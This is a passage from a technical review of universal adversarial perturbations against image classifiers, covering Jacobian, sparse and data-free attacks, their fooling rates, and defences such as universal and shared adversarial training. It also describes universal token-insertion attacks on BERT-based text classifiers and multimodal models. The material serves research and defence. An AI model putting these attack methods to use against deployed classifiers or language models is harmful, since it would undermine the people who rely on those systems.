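How strongly the final layer amplifies a disturbance also seems to matter. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared eight ResNet-50 networks, seven of them trained without labels. They measured how much a one-step attack on single images changed the direction of the class scores on average, and divided this by the average change in the direction of the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the network SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. This ratio and a similar one for the size of the change together explained 56% to 85% of the differences in lost accuracy, depending on the dataset. The relationship was much weaker after they fine-tuned the whole networks, and a fit with two predictors and only eight networks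 is likely to look good even without a real relationship.

The linear approximation can also fail for large steps. In the two-input example, the predicted change in the layer for a step of 0.1 along (1, −1) is (0.4, −0.1), close to the actual change of (0.4, −0.11). For a step of 1, the predicted change is (4, −1), but the actual change is (4, −2). Perturbations with an l-infinity norm of 10 are many times longer than the estimated distance to the boundary, so the approximation is probably poor for much of the network. Early layers come after fewer nonlinear operations, which may help explain why they often give better perturbations.

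Çağatan and colleagues also tested Khrulkov and Oseledets' method, under the name ASV. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with labels fell only from 76.1% to 64.3%, which made ASV the second weakest of 16 universal attacks on that network. The other seven ResNet-50s lost between 6 and 9 percentage points. A fooling rate of 44%, as in the original experiments, should lower accuracy by about 20 points or more, because the network misclassifies only 24% of the unperturbed images. A different choice of layer or norm budget could explain the smaller drop.

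### Changing only 5% of the pixels

Kuvshinova and colleagues adapted the method to produce sparse perturbations, which change only a few pixels. Their algorithm, a truncated power iteration, computes w = Aᵀy as before, sets all but the k largest entries of w to zero, and applies steps 5 and 6 to the result. This gives the best sparse v for the current y, because the largest entries of w contribute most to v·w.

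Truncating too early can leave the algorithm with the wrong pixels, so it starts with a larger k and reduces it in stages. In the two-input example, starting at (0, 1) with k = 1 gives w = (−1, 5), and the algorithm keeps the second input in every later round, with a stretch of 2.24. With k = 2 for one round, it moves to (−1, 1), where w is (−11, 6). Reducing k to 1 then selects the first input, which has a stretch of 3.16.

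For ImageNet, they limited the perturbation to 5% of the pixels, either 2,509 single pixels or 157 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. They computed it from 256 images and used another 5,000 to choose the layer, the patch size and q. They also ran the original dense method, which changes every pixel, after a similar search for the best layer and q.

| Network | Sparse, 5% of pixels | Dense, l-infinity budget 10 |
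|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 89.1% | 34.3% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 85.0% | 27.9% |
| ResNet101 | 94.6% | 50.1% |
| ResNet152 | 94.8% | 35.9% |
| WideResNet101 | 94.4% | 36.4% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 43.4% | 31.1% |
| ViT (transformer) | 52.5% | 26.0% |

The sparse perturbation fooled six of the nine networks on more than half of the images. However, the comparison with the dense perturbation strongly favours the sparse one, because its pixels may change by the full range from 0 to 255. Before clipping to valid pixel values, changing 2,509 pixels by 255 gives an l2 length of about 12,800 if one colour channel changes and 22,100 if all three do, compared with about 3,900 for the dense perturbation. The sparse pattern is also easy to see, although people can still recognise the objects. Random changes of the same size to the same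 number of pixels would be a better baseline for judging how much the singular vectors contribute.

Changing fewer pixels also had some effect, and on four convolutional networks, changing between 0.27% and 0.56% of the pixels was enough to match the dense perturbation. Sparse perturbations often transferred well between networks. One computed for ViT fooled ResNet101 on 98% of images, more than the one computed for ResNet101 itself, but it fooled EfficientNetB3 on only 10%.

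The sparse attack worked best with q = 1 on all nine networks, and larger values also weakened the dense attack on most of them, so the preference for q = 5 on VGG-19 does not seem to be general. The dense fooling rates are mostly well below the 44% to 60% in the original paper, despite four times as many images. On ResNet152, the dense method reached 35.9% with 256 images, while Zhang and colleagues report 83.9% for DM-UAP with 500 images and the same norm budget. Earlier layers still tended to give better perturbations.

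### Transformers and language models

Jacobian singular vectors can fool the vision transformers ViT and DeiT, though less often than they fool most of the convolutional networks in the table. On ViT, the sparse perturbation formed a nearly regular grid along the edges of the patches into which the network divides an image. This pattern apparently exploits a weakness in how the architecture processes images, which convolutional networks do not share in the same form.

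Çağatan and colleagues report a much stronger effect, with an accuracy of exactly 0.10% on all four of their vision transformers. This is probably a numerical error. A network that gives every image the same label gets 0.10% accuracy on 1,000 equally common classes, and it might do this if the perturbation contained invalid numbers.

*Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models* (Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to text, attacking sentence classifiers based on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The attack inserts the same few tokens (words or parts of words) at the start of every input, since a sentence has no pixels to adjust. The algorithm represents each inserted token as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, uses Jacobian products to find the mixture that would disturb a hidden layer most, and then selects actual tokens.

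With up to six tokens, the layerwise attack's fooling rate averaged 43.2% across the three models and five datasets, compared with 43.1% for an earlier attack on the models' final output. When Tsymboi and colleagues transferred the tokens to another model, the layerwise attack's fooling rate was 9.3 percentage points higher on average. They tried 72 combinations of layer and q for each case, which gave the layerwise attack more chances to find good tokens. Later layers generally worked best, unlike in the image results. Tsymboi and colleagues suggest this is because training a language model for a particular task mainly changes its later layers.

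Some recent attacks still aim to disturb hidden layers but don't use singular vectors. *LAMP* (2026) computes universal perturbations for models that answer questions about several images at once. One term in its loss rewards differences in direction between the hidden states of clean and perturbed inputs across all layers of the language decoder. Two other terms target the model's attention weights and its answers, so the optimisation takes account of the output as well as the size of the internal disturbance.

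## Universal perturbations made without data

The Jacobian method needs a few dozen photographs because a hidden layer's Jacobian differs from image to image. Data-free methods build a universal perturbation from the network alone. The best of them now fool the VGG networks nearly as often as methods that use ImageNet training images do.

In a network with ReLU units, the Jacobian of layer k at an image x is a product:

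J_k(x) = W_k D_{k−1}(x) W_{k−1} … D₁(x) W₁

The W matrices contain the weights. Each D_i(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is active at x and a 0 for every unit that ReLU sets to zero. Only the D matrices depend on the image. An attacker who has the network but no images therefore lacks only these, and the data-free methods differ mainly in how they replace them.

### Maximising the activations

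The first data-free method came from Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*. It gives the network the perturbation v as if it were an image, and adjusts v so that every convolutional layer responds strongly:

Loss = −log( l̄₁(v) · l̄₂(v) · … · l̄_K(v) ), with ‖v‖_∞ ≤ 10

Here l̄_i(v) is the average output of layer i after its ReLU. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so doubling a layer's average output lowers the loss by the same amount whichever layer it is. Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 would only add a constant to the loss, which avoids the scale problem of the Jacobian singular value.

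The algorithm starts v at random pixel values between −10 and 10, follows the gradient of the loss and clips v after each step. Many pixels soon reach the limit, where clipping cancels further changes, so every 300 steps the algorithm shrinks v to the range from −5 to 5. It stops when the loss levels off or when the fooling rate peaks on 1,000 held-out images, which are the only images it uses.

Fast Feature Fool reached 80.9% on CaffeNet and 81.6% on VGG-F, but only 56.4% on GoogLeNet, 47.1% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on VGG-19. It took one or two minutes per network, while the 2017 algorithm took one to four hours.

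Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the average output of each layer with the l2 norm of that output. Their method, GD-UAP, shrinks v only when few new pixels are reaching the limit. It stops when the fooling rate no longer improves on 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, which is unrelated to the ImageNet training set.

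This loss is closely related to the Jacobian method. In a ReLU network without bias terms, a layer's output at v is exactly its Jacobian at v multiplied by v. GD-UAP therefore also searches for a vector that the network stretches a lot, but it takes the D matrices from the perturbation itself instead of from photographs. It also gives v and −v different losses, because they activate different units.

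But the D matrices at v may be poor substitutes for those at real images. During the optimisation the input lies between −10 and 10, while a real image has values up to 255 and activates different units. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu therefore added v to Gaussian noise with the same mean as the training images and a spread that keeps 99.9% of values between 0 and 255. They also tried the same loss with real training images.

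| Network | Perturbation alone | With mean and range | With training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| VGG-F | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| VGG-16 | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% |

On average, the mean and range raise the fooling rate by about 12 percentage points, half as much as real images do. They help least relative to real images on ResNet-152, where they raise the rate by 7.5 points and real images raise it by 36.9.

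It is not obvious why a vector v that excites the network by itself should also disrupt its response to photographs. Mopuri and colleagues compared the size of VGG-16's last convolutional output for v alone with the size of the change v causes in that output for a photograph. The two sizes, which would be equal in a linear network, differed but were strongly correlated during the optimisation. This is only moderate evidence of a link, because both sizes tend to grow as the perturbation develops.

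The loss doesn't use classes, so it also works on networks that have no decision boundary. With the mean and range, it reduced a depth-estimation network's share of pixels with roughly correct distances from 83% to 46%.

### A class-wise perturbation in closed form

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* removes the D matrices by deleting the activation functions and replacing max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, with average-pooling. The resulting network is linear, with class scores Ux + b, where U has one row u_i for each class. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so one backward pass per class, from any input, gives all of U.

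In this linear network, the boundary between classes j and i has a normal parallel to u_i − u_j. The best target class i differs between images, so the method averages over all K − 1 alternatives:

v_j = ε · sign( average of u_i over all i ≠ j, minus u_j )

Apart from the sign function, v_j is thus an average of the linear network's boundary normals for class j, which are not scaled to length 1. Computing v_j takes seconds and requires no iterative search.

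The attacker has to know the image's class, because the average over all pairs of classes is zero. The normal from j to i is the opposite of the normal from i to j, so the two cancel. But an attacker who only wants to keep the network from predicting class j can add v_j to every image.

With ε = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the class-wise perturbations fooled five ImageNet networks on 34% to 52% of images, compared with 8% to 10% for random noise. They also transferred well between networks. The perturbations made for ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 48.1% of images, slightly more than those made for VGG-16 itself.

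The method makes two approximations, and the paper tests how much each one worsens the results. It begins with an attack that linearises the real network around each image and steps towards the nearest class.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised at each image, nearest class | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Linearised at each image, average of the other classes | 81.5% | 83.9% | 96.2% |
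| Nonlinearities removed, average of the other classes | 87.5% | 51.8% | 46.0% |

On VGG-16, not knowing the nearest class lowers performance by only three percentage points, while removing the nonlinearities lowers it by 50. The missing D matrices therefore matter much more than the missing target class.

The linear network can fail completely. For example, suppose that one hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁), another computes ReLU(−x₁), and the score is their sum, which equals |x₁|. Without the ReLUs the sum is x₁ − x₁ = 0, so the linear network gives no gradient even though x₁ determines the score. The method still fools VGG-16 on 46% of images, which suggests that such cancellation is far from complete in real networks.

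The fooling rate also varies widely between classes. For VGG-16, it was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. A class's rates on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 differed by only 11 percentage points on average, so some classes seem easier to fool than others whatever the network.

### Singular vectors of the weight matrices

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, use the weights one layer at a time. Their method, IntriUAP, rests on the following argument:

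1. ReLU and max-pooling have a Lipschitz constant of 1, which means that they never increase the distance between two inputs.
2. Only the linear layers can therefore amplify a perturbation. Each amplifies it by at most its largest singular value, and the product of these values limits the amplification by the whole network.
3. The unit vector that layer k amplifies most is its top right singular vector, a_k.
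4. An ideal perturbation would thus arrive at every layer k pointing along a_k.

The first step is not quite right for networks whose pooling windows overlap, because a change to one value can appear in several outputs. The limit in the second step can be far above the true amplification. If one layer multiplies the first of two inputs by 10 and the next layer multiplies the second by 10, the limit is 100, but no input grows more than tenfold.

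No single perturbation can usually match every a_k, so IntriUAP looks for a compromise. Let δ_k(v) be the change that v causes in the input to layer k. The method maximises

|δ₁(v)·a₁| + |δ₂(v)·a₂| + … , with ‖v‖_∞ ≤ 10

The method computes the vectors a_k once. It then repeatedly passes an artificial image through the network with and without v, computes the changes δ_k and the gradient of the sum, and updates and clips v. Matrices for convolutional layers are large but have a regular structure. Their singular vectors are Fourier patterns if the filter wraps around at the edges.

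In the published formulas, δ_{k+1} is W_kδ_k, which does not depend on the artificial image. But the fooling rate on VGG-16 varied with the image, from 93.4% with one based on ImageNet's mean colour and range to 86.0% with Gaussian noise and 80.4% with uniform noise. The implementation presumably keeps the nonlinear layers, in which case the D matrices come from the artificial image.

Using 64 photographs, the Jacobian method fooled VGG-16 on 52% of images and VGG-19 on 60%. IntriUAP used no photographs and reached 93.4% and 92.3% on the same networks. (Yan and Tian list 52%, 60% and 44% for the Jacobian method on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, but these appear to be the published rates for VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50.) IntriUAP targets many layers instead of one, which may explain much of the improvement. A control that replaced the vectors a_k with random directions would show how much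 the singular vectors contribute.

IntriUAP does not need the whole network. The table shows the fooling rates when the attacker has only the first part of it.

| Network | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.4% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.7% | 56.2% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| VGG-16 | 58.0% | 67.1% | 91.5% | 93.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 78.6% | 91.3% | 92.3% |

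Having half the layers leads to a loss of 4% for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but 26 percentage points for VGG-16 and 14 for VGG-19. Yan and Tian summarise the loss as only 4%.

### Artificial images

A third approach keeps an ordinary attack but replaces the photographs. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) introduced a loss that needs no labels. The loss is the cosine similarity between the network's class scores for x and for x + v, and the algorithm adjusts v to minimize it.

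With only 64 photographs and random crops, flips and rotations, this loss reached 96.0% on VGG-16, 94.9% on VGG-19 and 91.8% on ResNet-50, far above the Jacobian method's rates with the same number of images.

For the data-free version, Zhang and colleagues wanted artificial images that are smooth within small areas, as photographs are, but contain both coarse and fine patterns. They used "jigsaw" images made of patches of varying size. The table gives average fooling rates on five ImageNet networks.

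| Images used in the optimisation | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 61.4% |
| Flat images | 62.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 67.9% |
| Jigsaw images of one fineness | 79.4% |
| Jigsaw images of varying fineness | 84.1% |

The jigsaw images contain no objects, so the improvement over noise must come from simpler properties such as edges and smooth areas. These properties probably make the units' pattern of activity more like the one a photograph produces.

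Zhang and colleagues also studied dominant labels. One of their perturbations for VGG-16 had a fooling rate of 97.4% and moved 90.1% of all images to "brain coral". The size of that class's region does not seem to explain this. The region would have to fill more of the image space than the other 999 classes together, but when they added random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of the labels, only 0.1% of images were classified as "brain coral". Computing the perturbation from images of a single class barely lowered the fooling rate, and changing that class changed the dominant label.

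They attribute the dominant label to the network's response to the perturbation v alone. The classes that scored highest for v alone were almost the same, and in almost the same order, as those that scored highest on average for the perturbed images. The response to a perturbed image was more similar to the response to the original image in the first few layers, but to the response to v in most later layers. The team had earlier found that a targeted perturbation has features of its own, and these results extend that finding to untargeted perturbations.

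A few images kept their original labels under almost every perturbation. Two perturbations for VGG-16 each left about 1,300 of the 50,000 validation images with their original labels, and 1,028 images were in both groups. Two groups of that size chosen at random would share about 34 images. The resistant images tended to contain strong edges or repeated patterns.

Zhang and colleagues then made perturbations without using a network or data. A plain checkerboard reduced the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks to 25.3%, while uniform noise left it at 67.3%. They allowed pixel changes of about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, two and a half times the usual limit. Even so, the experiment shows that some effective directions depend little on any particular network's weights, as expected from the earlier results with Fourier patterns.

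### Early layers and regions of the perturbation

Two later methods return to the activation loss and improve its inputs. *TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) takes each convolutional layer's output before the ReLU, then maximises the size of the positive values and minimises the size of the negative ones. A slightly negative value can then become positive, which switches its unit on, and later steps can increase it further. On ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, the negative term raised fooling rates by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points.

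The method also ignores the later layers, since early layers detect general patterns and later ones are more specific to a network. For ResNet-152, it uses the first 30% of the layers for positive values and the first 20% for negative values. During the optimisation, the input changes from simple noise and jigsaw images to more complex ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the role of early layers by making two perturbations for VGG-16, one using the first 80% of the layers and the other using only the last 20%. The network labelled the first perturbation alone "theater curtain", which was also its most common label for images perturbed with it. It labelled the second perturbation "obelisk", but its most common label for the images perturbed with that one was "brass". In this example, the perturbation's own features seem to dominate the images only when it disturbs the early layers.

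PSP-UAP, by Lee and colleagues, uses the unfinished perturbation as its source of images. A network may give different labels to different parts of a perturbation. In one case it labelled the whole pattern "safe" and smaller regions "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Each step of the algorithm uses this variety as follows:

1. Add random noise to the current perturbation v.
2. Cut out ten random regions and enlarge each to full size.
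3. Rotate, rescale or shuffle the pieces of each region at random.
4. Add v and compute the activation loss, with more weight on regions whose predicted class probabilities v changes least.
5. Update v and clip it.

The printed loss puts the weight inside the logarithm, where a constant weight would not affect the gradient, so the code presumably applies it differently. In tests on ResNet-152, random rotations, rescaling and shuffling lowered the fooling rate when the input was only noise but raised it when the input came from the perturbation. Lee and colleagues chose several settings by testing on 1,000 ImageNet training images, so the method is not entirely free of data.

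*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses the jigsaw images from TRM-UAP to compute a universal perturbation without photographs. This perturbation interferes with image-editing models rather than classifiers.

### Fooling rates on the same networks

The next table compares the methods with an l-infinity budget of 10. In the white-box columns, the attacker computes the perturbation on the network under attack. The class-wise method is absent because it requires the image's class. The table includes methods from before 2025 for historical context.

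| Method | Period | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool, Mopuri and Garg | History (2017) | 47.1% | 43.6% | – | 56.4% |
| GD-UAP with mean and range, Mopuri and colleagues | History (2018) | 63.1% | 64.7% | 37.3% | 71.4% |
| Jigsaw images, Zhang and colleagues | History (2021) | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% | 87.6% |
| TRM-UAP, Liu and colleagues | History (2023) | 94.3% | 91.4% | 67.5% | 85.3% |
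| IntriUAP, Yan and Tian | 2025 | 93.4% | 92.3% | 65.5% | 60.4% |
| PSP-UAP, Lee and colleagues | 2025 | 96.3% | 94.7% | 85.7% | 81.4% |

For transfer, the attacker computes the perturbation on VGG-16 and applies it to another network.

| Method | Period | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | History (2017) | 42.0% | – | 34.3% |
| GD-UAP with mean and range | History (2018) | 56.0% | 36.8% | 46.6% |
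| Jigsaw images | History (2021) | 76.8% | 38.4% | 49.0% |
| TRM-UAP | History (2023) | 89.7% | 61.4% | 54.0% |
| IntriUAP | 2025 | 82.2% | 35.7% | 36.8% |
| PSP-UAP | 2025 | 92.6% | 74.1% | 64.9% |

The TRM-UAP transfer rates follow Lee and colleagues' reading of the original results. Liu and colleagues' own caption swaps the source and target networks.

Differences of a few percentage points between papers mean little. When Liu and colleagues ran GD-UAP in their own setup, it reached 90.0% on VGG-16 instead of the original 63.1%, but only 45.9% on GoogLeNet instead of 71.4%. The improvement since 2017 is too large and too consistent for differences in setup to explain all of it, but they may explain much of the apparent gain on VGG-16.

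PSP-UAP often transfers better than perturbations computed from ImageNet photographs. It reached 88.6% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, compared with 81.8% for SGA-UAP, a strong 2023 method that uses training images. SGA-UAP did better on ResNet-152 itself, the network it had access to, with 94.0% compared with 85.7% for PSP-UAP. This may be because optimising on photographs fits the perturbation more closely to one network's responses.

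### How much of the shared structure is in the weights

These results imply that a trained network's weights contain much of the information needed to find directions that affect most photographs, which is plausible because the network learned those weights from photographs. The results do not show that the perturbations lie along the shared boundary normals. None of these methods computes the normals at real images, and a high fooling rate could also come from curved boundaries or from several boundaries close to each image. A direct test would take little compute, requiring only the dot products between a finished perturbation and DeepFool normals at a few hundred photographs.

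The closest thing to such a test is a comparison on MNIST. The closed-form perturbation for the digit 0 aligned with the first few singular vectors of fast gradient sign attacks, and random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled the network on 36% of images on average. That perturbation, computed from the weights alone, therefore captured part of what those attacks share. However, fast gradient sign directions are not boundary normals, and MNIST is a very simple case.

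An experiment with noise suggests that the boundary is less informative without photographs. When Mopuri and colleagues ran the 2017 algorithm on Gaussian noise with the right mean and range, the resulting perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 10.6% of images, about the same as a random perturbation. The boundary near noise may face in different directions from the boundary near photographs. The algorithm may also have stopped too early, because it only has to change the labels of the noise images. Noise can still be of some use as a substitute, since a perturbation made from Gaussian noise with Zhang and colleagues' loss fooled the same network on 48.7% of images.

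Current methods work poorly on vision transformers. PSP-UAP fooled ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, on 86.6% of images, but fooled the transformer DeiT3 on only 9.5%. The perturbation computed on DeiT3 fooled five older convolutional networks more often, on 43% of images on average. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss, which earlier researchers designed for convolutional networks. *FG-UAP* used images to find effective universal perturbations for transformers, but maximising activations without data does not seem to find them.

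## Universal perturbations against robust models

A network could resist universal perturbations in two ways. The boundary normals at different images could be less closely related, so that no single vector crosses many boundaries. Or the boundaries could lie farther from the images, so that a vector within the norm budget does not reach them even along a shared direction. Adversarial training might cause either or both.

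### The spectrum after adversarial training

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* provides the most direct measurement, comparing an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one. For each network, the fast gradient sign perturbations of the test images form a matrix. The singular values of this matrix fall more slowly for the adversarially trained network. Random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled the ordinary network on 36% of held-out images on average, and the adversarially trained network on 1.7%. The paper concludes that the adversarially trained network has no shared directions, so no single vector can fool it on many images.

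This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment covers one network of each kind, and MNIST digits are small, simple and always bright on a dark background. The fooling test also doesn't separate the effect of shared directions from the effect of distance to the boundary. A network with smaller gradients generally has more distant boundaries, so it is harder to fool in every direction.

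By a rough calculation, moving every boundary about six times as far from its image would produce the whole drop in fooling rate, from 36% to 1.7%, without changing any singular vector. The calculation assumes, like the earlier estimate for CaffeNet, that each image has one flat boundary, always at the same distance. If distance is measured in standard deviations of the random vector's component along the normal, the boundary is 0.36 away at a fooling rate of 36% and 2.12 away at a rate of 1.7%.

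The slower fall of the singular values is better evidence that the directions themselves changed, although the sign step could also contribute to it. If adversarial training leaves tiny gradients at many pixels, their signs may be close to random, and the sign step gives them the same weight as large gradients, which would flatten the spectrum.

The closest measurement on CIFAR-10 suggests the opposite. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under perturbation. They computed the singular vectors of each network's l2 perturbations, then measured the average squared component of l-infinity, l2 and l1 perturbations along each vector. For the ordinary network, the l-infinity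 and l1 perturbations had sizeable components along almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions, whereas for the TRADES network all three kinds lay mostly within the first 250.

These perturbations are not boundary normals either, and the two experiments differ in their images, networks and attacks. Adversarial training on natural images may make the perturbations smoother, and smooth patterns span fewer dimensions. Whatever the reason, the CIFAR-10 result means that robustness does not always come with a flatter spectrum. In the flat-boundary theorem, the length of a universal perturbation grows with √m‖r‖. Reducing m from 3,000 to 250 shortens it by a factor of 3.5, but the perturbation would still get longer if the distance ‖r‖ grew by more than that factor.

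*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) builds its training perturbations from seven directions in a 784-dimensional input space. Removing the part of an adversarial perturbation that lies in this subspace removes about two thirds of its effect, while removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace does almost nothing. The resulting networks are as robust as those from adversarial training with several gradient steps when the perturbation budget is very small, but less robust at larger budgets. These results suggest that a few directions matter a lot for training, but they don't show how training changes the singular value spectrum.

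A literature search found no spectrum of boundary normals for adversarially trained ImageNet networks or for recent robust models. The evidence on whether adversarial training spreads out the normals therefore consists of one result on MNIST and a conflicting one on CIFAR-10.

### Training on a fixed set of perturbations

The simplest defence is to compute some universal perturbations and train the network to ignore them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on VGG-F. They computed ten perturbations and trained the network for five more epochs, adding one of the ten to each image with probability one half. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network, because adding it at full size led to more overfitting.

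They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network with the usual l-infinity budget of 10. Its fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. A second round, with ten new perturbations and another five epochs, gave 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring the rate below 76.2%. The error rate on clean images rose slightly.

The diversity of universal perturbations can explain why retraining helps so little. If the effective directions fill a 400-dimensional subspace, a new random direction in it has on average only 2.5% of its squared length in the span of ten others. Retraining still lowered the fooling rate by 17.5 percentage points, so some of what the network learned must have carried over to new directions.

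Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, attribute the weakness of defences that train on a fixed pool of perturbations to overfitting, because the pool isn't updated as the network changes. On CIFAR-10, they compared ordinary adversarial training with this defence and with one by Perolat and colleagues, which keeps adding new perturbations to the pool. Ordinary adversarial training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than either, and took 189 seconds per epoch, compared with 3,118 and 3,840 for the other two.

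### Universal adversarial training

The remedy is to update the perturbation throughout training. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, look for network weights w that keep the average loss low under the worst single perturbation v:

min over w, max over ‖v‖_p ≤ ε, of (1/N) Σ ℓ(w, x_i + v)

Solving the inner problem from scratch after every change to the weights would take far too long. Their algorithm therefore keeps one perturbation and improves it a little at a time:

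1. Take a small batch of training images and add v to all of them.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the average loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to v.
4. Change every entry of v by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Clip v to the range from −ε to ε and go on to the next batch.

Each step in v is as large as the whole budget, so any pixel can go from one limit to the other in two batches. Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a gradually updated perturbation can keep up with the changing weights, but steps of this size should help. When Shafahi and colleagues used plain gradient steps instead, the network they trained was relatively easy to fool.

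The method takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version computes the gradients for the weights and for v in the same backward pass, which adds almost nothing to the training time.

To test the finished networks, Shafahi and colleagues computed new universal perturbations by gradient ascent on the average loss. They capped the loss for each image so that the attack couldn't raise the average by making the loss on a few images very large. They also attacked each image separately with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the norm budget after each one. The table shows the accuracy of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

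| Training | Clean images | Universal perturbation | Individual PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, one gradient step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

Universal adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and the universal perturbation then lowers accuracy by only another 1.7 points. The version that needs less compute had the same clean accuracy and 86.1% accuracy under attack.

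On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 10, the loss of clean accuracy was larger. An ordinary AlexNet had an accuracy of 56.4% on clean images and 3.9% under a universal perturbation. With universal adversarial training, these accuracies were 49.5% and 42.0%, and with the version that needs less computation, they were 48.4% and 28.3%. For a ResNet-101, Shafahi and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 7.2% for an ordinary network under attack, but their wording leaves some doubt about whether the 74.4% refers to perturbed or clean images.

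### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues start from ordinary adversarial training and explain why it should also help against universal perturbations. They compare a network's average loss on clean images, its average loss under the worst universal perturbation, and its average loss when every image has its own worst perturbation:

clean loss ≤ universal loss ≤ individual loss

The first inequality holds because an attacker can choose v = 0. The second holds because an attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each image can also use the same one for every image. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the individual loss, which is an upper bound on the universal loss. But the bound may be loose, and training may reduce clean accuracy to protect against perturbations that no universal attack could use.

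Shared adversarial training uses a tighter bound on the universal loss. It divides each batch into groups of s images, called heaps, and computes one perturbation for each heap. With s = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training. Merging two heaps restricts the attacker to one perturbation for both, so the worst-case loss cannot rise. Larger heaps therefore tighten the bound. The total computation stays about the same because the number of gradient evaluations does not change.

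Large heaps also steer training towards directions shared across images, because the attack follows the heap's average gradient, where the parts specific to individual images largely cancel out.

Mummadi and colleagues measure robustness by the smallest l-infinity norm at which they could find a universal perturbation that causes errors on 75% of images. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 and on 200 ImageNet classes, with norms on the 0 to 255 scale.

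| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Norm for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| | Shared, s = 64 | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| | Shared, s = 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| | Adversarial, s = 1 | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| | Shared, s = 32 | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| | Shared, s = 32 | 75.2% | 19.7 |
| | Adversarial, s = 1 | 74.8% | 20.2 |
| | Shared, s = 32 | 72.7% | 25.6 |
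| | Adversarial, s = 1 | 71.8% | 23.9 |

On CIFAR-10, shared adversarial training raises the norm that a universal perturbation needs by about 5 at the same clean accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues also report a clear advantage on ImageNet, but their figures show a small one at best for accuracies around 72% to 75%. Some of the ImageNet norms fall as the training perturbations get larger, which suggests that the attack sometimes missed a smaller universal perturbation, so differences of one or two units may mean little.

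Robust training also weakened the dominant labels. On the ImageNet classes, an untargeted universal perturbation moved nearly all images to the same class when the network was trained without adversarial examples. After adversarial training, whether ordinary or shared, the errors were spread over many more classes. A dominant label gives the boundary normals a consistent sign, so weakening it may partly explain why these networks are harder to fool with one fixed vector. However, Mummadi and colleagues did not measure the normals.

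### Penalising the Jacobian

The Jacobian method for building universal perturbations suggests a defence in which the network is trained to have a small Jacobian. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Martinez Rego and Lupu, 2021) does this with the Jacobian of the class scores rather than that of a hidden layer.

Let J_i be this Jacobian at image i. A small perturbation v changes the scores by about J_i v. If J_N is the stack of Jacobians for N images, then

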